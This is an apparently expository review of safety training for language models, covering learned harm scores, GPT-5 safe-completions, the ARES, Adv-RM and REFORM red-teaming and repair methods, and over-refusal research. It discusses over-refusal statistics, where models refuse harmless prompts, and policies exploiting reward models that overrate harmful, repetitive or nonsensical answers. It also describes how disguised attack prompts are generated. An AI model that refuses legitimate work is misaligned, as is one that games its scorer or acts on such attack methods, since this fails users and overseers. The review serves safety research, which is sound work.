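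We would expect this pattern if a policy learned to avoid harm that small guard models detect and kept much of the rest. With reasoning, the answers that only Qwen3-235B flagged fell just from 15.2% to 14.0% of the total under the same assumption, while those that WildGuard flagged fell from 41.0% to 2.6%. This isn't proof, because Qwen3-235B may simply be too strict about partial answers to dangerous questions, and the Qwen team doesn't report human labels that would settle the disagreement. WildGuard also wasn't the harm model used in training, so showing that training had favoured missed harm would require Qwen3Guard's verdicts on the answers that Qwen3-235B flagged.

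The 2,000 harmful test prompts came from the evaluation set of WildJailbreak, a public collection. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* doesn't specify whether they were plain requests or adversarial ones, so it is not entirely clear how hard the test was. The training prompts, from the same collection, included both kinds. The untrained model failed on at least a third of the test prompts by either judge's count, so many were probably adversarial.

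Similar prompts had appeared in training, so the results don't show how the policy would handle unfamiliar attacks. Such attacks are a concern with this guard model because the larger 8-billion-parameter version detected only about a third of the new harmful prompts in Young's test.

The choice of training prompts may have limited the harm that training could reinforce or correct. The team sampled eight answers to each prompt and dropped prompts whose answers were all safe or all unsafe, because they gave no contrast to learn from. If Qwen3Guard made those judgements, this step would also have removed prompts where the model missed the harm in all eight answers, so training would not have corrected those answers or directly reinforced them.

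### Safe-completions in GPT-5

OpenAI's earlier reasoning models, such as o3, learned either to comply with a request or to refuse it, depending largely on the intent the prompt suggested. Yuan and colleagues illustrate the weakness of this approach with two requests for the same details about igniting a material used in fireworks. The model o3 answered the neutrally worded request in full and refused the more suspicious one. GPT-5, which learned through *safe-completion* training, withheld the details even when the request was worded neutrally, and suggested safer sources of help.

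The reward is the product of a helpfulness score $h$ and a safety score $s$. The safety score is 1 for an answer that fully complies with OpenAI's content policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and something in between for a borderline one. The helpfulness score is high if the answer does what the user asked, or refuses with a good explanation and useful alternatives. Both reward models score only the final answer, while the harm models for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-4B-SafeRL also score the reasoning.

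A mildly harmful answer can still get a higher reward than a safe one, even when the safety model detects the harm. An answer with $h = 1$ and $s = 0.7$ gets 0.7, more than a fully safe answer with $h = 0.6$. But a detected severe violation gets nothing, so the detected harm that still gets rewarded should mostly be mild.

The definition of helpfulness matters more when the harm model misses a harmful answer. In Safe RLHF, a refusal usually ranks low for helpfulness, which gives the missed answer a large lead. If a good refusal can earn a helpfulness score of 0.8, a missed harmful answer with $h = 1$ and $s = 1$ leads by only 0.2. Training still favours the harmful answer, but less strongly. Qwen's refusal penalty instead widens the lead.

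Yuan and colleagues tested two pairs of models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use. The models in one pair were similar to OpenAI's o4-mini and differed only in their method of safety training. The other pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which also differ in many other ways. A reasoning model graded the answers against OpenAI's policy.

GPT-5 gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on *dual-use* prompts, where the user's intent is unclear, and by 10 points on malicious ones. In the controlled pair of models, safe-completion training helped on dual-use prompts but made little difference on malicious ones, so part of GPT-5's advantage probably comes from other changes to the model.

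GPT-5's remaining unsafe answers were also less severe than o3's. Among the unsafe answers to 620 biology prompts where a detailed answer could help someone cause serious harm, 14.7% of GPT-5's posed a moderate or high risk, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The controlled pair showed a shift in the same direction, which suggests that the training method contributed to it.

Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, gave broadly similar verdicts on answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity. They rated 90% of GPT-5's answers safe and the rest unsafe or borderline unsafe. They rated 85% of o3's answers safe and gave the lowest rating to twice as many of them as of GPT-5's. In the controlled pair, safe-completion training raised the share of safe answers from 87% to 90% and cut the number of lowest ratings by a third.

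None of these results came from red-teaming, so they can't be compared with R1's 85.9% on jailbreaks. Some of the ChatGPT users had harmful aims, but they were not systematically attacking the model, and none of their prompts targeted weaknesses discovered in GPT-5.

The milder failures fit the prediction that multiplying the scores allows only mild harm. They would also be expected if the safety model caught severe violations but missed subtle ones. The safety model's scores for the failed answers would distinguish between these explanations, but Yuan and colleagues don't report them.

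### Newer frontier models

The account of how OpenAI rewarded GPT-5 in training isn't evidence of how it rewarded the models it released later. Test results can't show this either, because models trained in very different ways can refuse the same requests.

A developer's general description of training may not show whether a model was trained with separate scores for helpfulness and harm. Yuan and colleagues cite the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the safety document Anthropic published with the model, which reports a preference for answers that both comply with policy and are more helpful. They note that this balances similar aims without explicitly optimising a combination of separate scores. Unless the developer of a newer frontier model has disclosed separate scores, readers can't assume the model was trained with them or attribute its failures to errors in a learned harm score.

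## Finding and repairing failures that the model and its harm model share

Harm that the harm model misses needs a different repair from harm that it detects but the training objective allows. Limiting the highest harm scores can remove harm that is already flagged, and coverage control can slow the growth of missed harm, but neither improves the harm model's ability to recognise what it misses. That requires finding the answers it misjudges and retraining it on them.

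### Three types of failure

*ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents a system from Amazon and Stony Brook University that tests a policy and its scorer together. The policy is Qwen3-1.7B, a small open chat model. The scorer is a general reward model from the Skywork family, with 4 billion parameters, that rates the overall quality of answers. There is no separate cost model, so the reward model also has to mark down harmful answers, as a harm model would.

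A third language model, the *Safety Mentor*, runs the search. For each attempt it writes a disguised harmful request, a harmful answer to that request and a safe answer. ARES then runs two tests. The policy answers the request, and a judge (another language model) scores the result from 0 for a full refusal to 5 for the most harmful content. Separately, the reward model scores the Mentor's harmful answer and its safe one. Together, the two tests sort each attempt:

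| | Reward model marks the harmful answer down | Reward model scores the harmful answer highly |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy answers safely** | No failure | Type A |
| **Policy answers harmfully** | Type B | Type C |

The supplied answer is meant to expose type A, in which only the reward model fails. If the policy always refuses a request, it never produces a harmful answer for the reward model to misjudge, so the error stays hidden until training happens to sample one. In type B, the policy fails and the reward model catches it. In type C, both fail, and nothing in the training loop would correct the answer.

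The paper is slightly unclear about type C. It defines the type by the reward model's score for the policy's own harmful answer, but the test it describes uses the Mentor's answer. The two answers can get different scores, because a reward model may give a high score to a polished harmful answer and a low score to a clumsy one. Anyone reusing the scheme should score both answers.

The Mentor assembles its requests from fixed lists of components. After 500 attempts with randomly chosen components, ARES gives more weight to those that have led to failures. The weight increases most when the judge rates the answer as very harmful and the reward model scores it highly, which steers the search towards type C. Repair with data from a purely random search gave a HarmBench safety rate of 0.88, compared with 0.95 for the weighted search.

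Before repair, 63.5% of attempts found a vulnerability. Liang and colleagues collected 4,000 examples in nine hours on eight GPUs. They don't report how many belonged to each type, so we can't tell how common the shared failures were.

### Why the reward model comes first

ARES repairs the reward model by training it on preference pairs from type A and type C failures, with the safe answer labeled as preferred. It then uses the repaired reward model to train the policy by reinforcement learning on prompts from type B and type C failures. Both stages also include general helpfulness data and harmless prompts that models tend to refuse by mistake.

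An invented example shows why the order matters. Suppose the policy gives four answers to a type C prompt, three harmful and one a refusal. The unrepaired reward model scores each harmful answer 3 and the refusal 1. The learning algorithm compares each score with the group's average, here 2.5, so it favours each harmful answer by 0.5 and penalises the refusal by 1.5. If the repair lowers the harmful answers' scores to −2, the average becomes −1.25, and training favours the refusal by 2.25 and penalises each harmful answer by 0.75. If all four answers are harmful, though, there is no refusal for training to reinforce, even with a perfect reward model.

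Liang and colleagues also trained the policy on ARES prompts without repairing the reward model. This gave a HarmBench safety rate of 0.86, compared with 0.95 for the full method. The policy-only version used 3,000 prompts and the full method used 4,000, but the full method had already reached 0.91 with 2,000, so the amount of data probably doesn't explain the gap.

Still, 0.86 is well above the 0.75 that the policy scored before any safety training, so training against the unrepaired reward model made the policy safer overall. That reward model evidently scored many harmful answers correctly. The paper argues that training against it would keep reinforcing unsafe behaviour, which might be true on type C prompts. No experiment repaired the policy first and the reward model second, so the evidence supports repairing both more directly than it supports repairing the reward model first.

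### What the repair achieved

The table shows the share of answers that the judge rated completely safe, except in the last row, which shows the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model refused (lower is better). Both kinds of safety training started from the model already trained to be helpful.

| | Original model | After helpfulness training | After training on PKU-SafeRLHF data | After ARES |
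|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARES red-team set | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| StrongREJECT | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| HarmBench | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF test | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| XSTest, wrong refusals | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The PKU-SafeRLHF version also repaired the reward model before the policy, so the last two columns mainly compare two sources of safety data. ARES did better with 4,000 examples than the PKU-SafeRLHF version did with 10,800 preference pairs. ARES's lead is widest on the red-team set, but those prompts came from the same kind of search as its training data. On HarmBench, which is a fairer test, ARES leads by 7 points.

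An answer counts as safe only if the judge scores it 0, which requires a full refusal. A careful answer that discusses the subject without helping anyone do harm could score 1 and count as unsafe, so some of ARES's lead may come from firmer refusals.

The second column shows that helpfulness training alone raised HarmBench safety from 0.66 to 0.75 and did not lower any of the four safety scores. This counts against any simple claim that pressure towards helpfulness always increases harm. The model's wrong refusals on XSTest also fell, so it was not simply refusing more of everything.

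The reward model is a likely reason. A Skywork reward model from the same series reduced missed harm in Wachi and colleagues' best-of-N experiment, whereas the Safe RLHF reward model, which was trained on helpfulness rankings that ignore harm, increased it. Sparrow also broke more rules after training on preference scores alone. So the effect of "helpfulness" training seems to depend on whether harmless answers already get higher helpfulness scores, though Liang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

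The reward model itself improved on RewardBench, a public test of picking the better of two answers. Its accuracy rose from 78.7% to 94.8% on one set of requests that a model should refuse. This is the most direct evidence that the repair fixed scoring errors, because the test result doesn't depend on the policy. Accuracy fell from 95.2% to 93.4% on XSTest prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless, where the reward model should prefer a real answer over a refusal.

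When the team searched the repaired system again, they found a vulnerability on only 4.3% of attempts. Liang and colleagues describe the remaining cases as more ambiguous and argue that training the system to eliminate them would cause too many refusals.

### Using the same diagnosis with a separate cost model

A single reward model can't show whether it missed the harm or noticed it and gave more weight to the answer's usefulness. Either way the score is high, and ARES records a failure of type A or C. A system with separate scores for reward $R$ and cost $C$ can distinguish these cases. For a harmful answer $h$ that the policy gives in place of a safe answer $s$, and leaving out the KL penalty:

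| Scores | Diagnosis | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| $C(h) \le 0$ | Missed harm | Label the answer as harmful and refit the cost model |
| $C(h) > 0$, but $R(h) - \lambda C(h) > R(s) - \lambda C(s)$ | Harm that the objective tolerates | Change the penalty or the constraint |
| $C(h) > 0$ and $R(h) - \lambda C(h) < R(s) - \lambda C(s)$ | The policy has not learned what the objective favours | Train the policy on more prompts of this kind |

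The idea of testing the scorer with supplied answers applies directly here, as does the reason for repairing it first. In Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues refitted the cost model before each later round, but they looked for prompts on which the policy failed. Testing the cost model with supplied answers would also reveal errors that the policy had not yet exploited.

Using ARES with a separate cost model would require different repair data. ARES retrains its reward model only with pairs, but a cost model also needs safe-or-unsafe labels to set its zero point. Liang and colleagues did not test this, so it is unknown how large the gains would be.

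### Adv-RM: training an attacker against the reward model

ARES searches through topics that its designers listed. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) presents Adv-RM, a method that doesn't need such a list. It uses reinforcement learning to train a second policy solely to find answers that a reward model overrates.

A high score alone doesn't show that an answer is overrated, because it may simply be good. Adv-RM therefore compares the target reward model $R_1$ with another reward model $R_2$, and pays the attacker

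$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x) \\ R_1(x,y) - K & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The threshold $T(x)$ is the average score that $R_1$ gives the starting model's answers to the prompt. The constant $K$ ensures that the second case is always worse than the first. Here $\lambda$ is a fixed weight, usually well above 1, and not the multiplier of Safe RLHF. At $\lambda = 10$, an answer that scores 1 from the target and −2 from the other model gives the attacker a reward of 21, while an answer that scores 3 and 1 gives it −7. The attacker therefore looks for answers that the second model scores as bad, rather than answers that both models score as good by different amounts. Weighting the two models equally cut the attack's success rate in a simulated test from 93% to 16%.

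Bukharin and colleagues attacked three open reward models with 27 to 340 billion parameters. In 79% to 100% of cases, human annotators agreed that the attacker's answer was worse than the answer the reward model had scored lower. One reward model gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, another to long answers with nonsense in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. Attacks on one model seldom worked on another, so a developer can't collect such answers once and use them to repair every reward model.

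To repair the reward model, the team paired each overrated answer with an ordinary answer of above-average score and marked the ordinary one as better. They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data, trained a new reward model from scratch, and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained against the repaired reward model kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against an ordinary one. The best quality they reached was only slightly higher in the simulated test, so the main benefit is that optimization can run longer before it does damage.

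The repair didn't measurably improve the reward model's safety score on RewardBench, which was 0.854 before and 0.851 after. That isn't surprising, since the attacker found gibberish and odd formatting, and no part of the method looks for harm. A developer could replace the two reward models with two harm models and reward the attacker for finding answers that one accepts and the other flags, but the paper doesn't test this.

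In one of its measurements, the disagreement between two reward models had almost no correlation with quality on ordinary answers (−0.05). On the attacker's answers, where the disagreement was much larger, the correlation was −0.70. This suggests that strong disagreement is a good way to find suspicious answers, but that penalising every small disagreement during training would mostly add noise.

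### REFORM: steering answers towards errors

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) presents REFORM, a method that finds errors without a second scorer. It uses the labels in the original preference data to look for good answers with low scores and bad answers with high scores. The high-scoring bad answers are the closest match to missed harm.

To produce a bad answer, REFORM starts with a policy that learned from the preference data with every label reversed, so its answers should be of the kind people rejected. The reward model then steers this policy as it writes. At each step, REFORM takes the five most likely next tokens (words or parts of words) and chooses the one that maximises

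$$r(x, y_{<i}, v) + \alpha \log \pi^{-}(v \mid x, y_{<i})$$

where $y_{<i}$ is the answer so far, $v$ is the candidate token, $r$ is the reward model's score for the partial answer and $\pi^{-}$ is the reversed policy. The second term keeps the text fluent. If the finished answer outscores the good answer from the original pair, REFORM keeps it as an error. For good answers, it uses a normally trained policy and steers towards low scores.

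Pathmanathan and Huang did this only for the 5% of training pairs that the reward model fitted best, because earlier work had found such pairs especially influential. They added the errors with correct labels, which made the dataset about 10% larger, and retrained the reward model from scratch. Fine-tuning the old model on only the new examples cut its accuracy on BeaverTails from 68.75% to 51.51%, barely better than guessing.

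The retrained model was more robust on average when the team made answers wordier or repeated, misspelled or capitalized harmful terms, though it was slightly less robust to capitals. Its accuracy on unmodified answers fell from 63.28% to 62.69% on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and from 68.75% to 67.01% on BeaverTails. Each test set had 512 pairs, so these drops amount to about three and nine pairs and may be due to chance. Gemini, a Google model, rated policies trained with the retrained model slightly less harmful.

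The evidence is weaker for missed harm than these results suggest. The paper's robustness measure alters only the preferred answer and counts how often it then loses to the other answer. It therefore tests whether the reward model unfairly marks down good answers, not whether it accepts altered harmful ones. REFORM also found fewer cases of wrongly accepted harmful answers. It found more when it considered ten tokens at each step instead of five, but the answers became less readable.

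Another limit is that an answer labelled "preferred" can itself be harmful, because annotators sometimes had to choose between two harmful answers. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model scores such an answer 3.3 and a garbled refusal −1.2. REFORM can add the refusal as a good example, but the harmful answer stays in the training data, still labelled as preferred.

### When the judge has the same blind spot

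All three methods need evidence, independent of the scorer they test, that an answer is bad. Adv-RM gets this evidence from another reward model, and REFORM gets it from existing labels. If both reward models overrate the same answer, Adv-RM's search is not directed toward it, a limitation that Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge.

ARES relies on its judge, so a mistake by the judge leads to the wrong repair. If the judge misses harm in the policy's answer, a type C failure looks like type A, and the reward model still gets a correction, but the prompt doesn't go into the policy's training. The same mistake makes a type B failure look like no failure. If the judge instead flags a harmless answer that the reward model scored highly, ARES records a type C failure, and the answer can enter the reward model's training pairs as the one that should score lower.

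Liang and colleagues checked the judge on 100 answers from the search. Three security researchers agreed with all of its "safe" verdicts and 96% of its "unsafe" ones. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, agreed with 98% of the "safe" verdicts and 97% of the "unsafe" ones. This is good evidence that the judge is reliable on the original policy's answers. But its "safe" verdicts were for explicit refusals, which are easy to recognise, and the check did not cover the repaired policy's answers. In the Qwen3-4B-SafeRL experiment, one judge accepted most of the trained policy's answers that the other flagged.

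The paper argues that the judge can't make the result circular, because the policy trains against the repaired reward model, not the judge. That removes one source of error, but the judge also produced the safety rates in the results table. Both the search and the final evaluation could therefore miss a kind of harm that the judge can't detect.

Another gap in ARES comes from its filter, ShieldGemma, which keeps only the Mentor's requests that it classifies as harmful. ShieldGemma models missed more than half of the harmful prompts in Young's tests. If the version in ARES is similar, the filter may discard some of the best-disguised requests before they reach the policy or the reward model. Human review of a random sample of discarded requests would show how often this happens.

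### Attacks outside the search

A low discovery rate after repair shows that the system resists the kind of attack that produced the repair data. ARES covers single text prompts that read as coherent requests. Liang and colleagues note that it may miss long conversations and images, and they did not design it to stop attacks that append computer-optimised strings of characters. Replacing the Mentor with a model from another family gave almost the same results, so the repair doesn't depend on one attacker's style. However, both Mentors composed requests in the same way.

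*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) tested whether resistance to one attack carries over to others. The researchers edited poor answers step by step to make a reward model prefer them to good ones. When the reward model had no special training, attacks that used its internal gradients to choose word swaps succeeded 95.3% of the time, and attacks that used swaps suggested by a separate language model succeeded 99.3%. Training against the gradient method cut its success rate to 68.3%, but the language-model method still succeeded 97.0% of the time.

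Combining several kinds of adversarial training gave the broadest protection. Swaps suggested by a language model still succeeded 97.0% of the time, but the average number of edits rose from about 49 to 83. The attacks had up to 512 steps, far more effort than most attackers would spend, so these rates are useful for comparing defences but are a poor guide to ordinary use. Tamber and colleagues conclude that no method was perfectly robust to any of the attacks. They also note that the Adv-RM paper did not test its repaired reward models against standard attacks like these.

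For training, it matters more whether a policy can still exploit the reward model. Policies trained against the hardened reward models drifted less from the reference policy, and a language-model judge preferred their answers in 46% of comparisons, against 39% to 43% for policies trained with the ordinary reward model. The gain is modest but statistically significant and, as with Adv-RM, concerns general quality rather than missed harm.

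### The rise in over-refusal

Training a model on disguised harmful requests can also teach it to refuse harmless ones that look similar. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They collected jailbreak prompts that sometimes worked on the model and, without using a reward model, trained it to imitate its own safe answers to them. The attack success rate on one test fell from 11.5% to between 2% and 3%, depending on how they chose the prompts. But its refusal rate rose from 20–22% to 74–84% on harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks, and from 4.5% to 32–36% on plain harmless prompts. Equally long training on ordinary harmless prompts caused a far smaller rise, so most of the increase came from the adversarial data.

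Adding an equal number of harmless prompts in the style of jailbreaks lowered the refusal rate on such prompts to 30–51%. The attack success rate rose to 5–8%, still below its starting level. The harmless examples recovered much of the lost usefulness, but the model remained more cautious than before.

One explanation, from Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, is that training also ties refusal to the harmless parts of a harmful request, such as a polite opening or an everyday task. When they removed the harmful intent from training requests and kept the rest, a model trained only on refusals rejected all of them. It refused less often when they reworded these requests to be less like the originals.

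The choice of harmless data matters more than its quantity. Xue and colleagues compared about 22,000 general instructions with 248 harmless requests built from the harmful training prompts. One Llama-based model refused 96% of school mathematics problems with the general instructions, but only 1% with the 248 requests. Attacks on one benchmark succeeded more often with the 248 requests, at 8% compared with 1.4%. The researchers used keywords to detect refusals and successful attacks, so a harmful answer that opened with an apology would have counted as safe.

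ARES includes harmless data for the same reason. Without it, the rate of wrong refusals on XSTest rose from 0.10 to 0.19, while the StrongREJECT safety rate rose only from 0.97 to 0.99. But XSTest consists mostly of short questions with alarming words, and ARES trains on longer requests that present harm as ordinary professional or educational work. People who really do such work would be the most likely to notice over-refusal, and XSTest contains few prompts like theirs. After Gupta and colleagues' adversarial training, the model refused harmless prompts that resembled the training attacks more than twice as often as plain ones, so ARES's rate of wrong refusals may be higher than 0.10 on legitimate requests written in the same style as its attacks.
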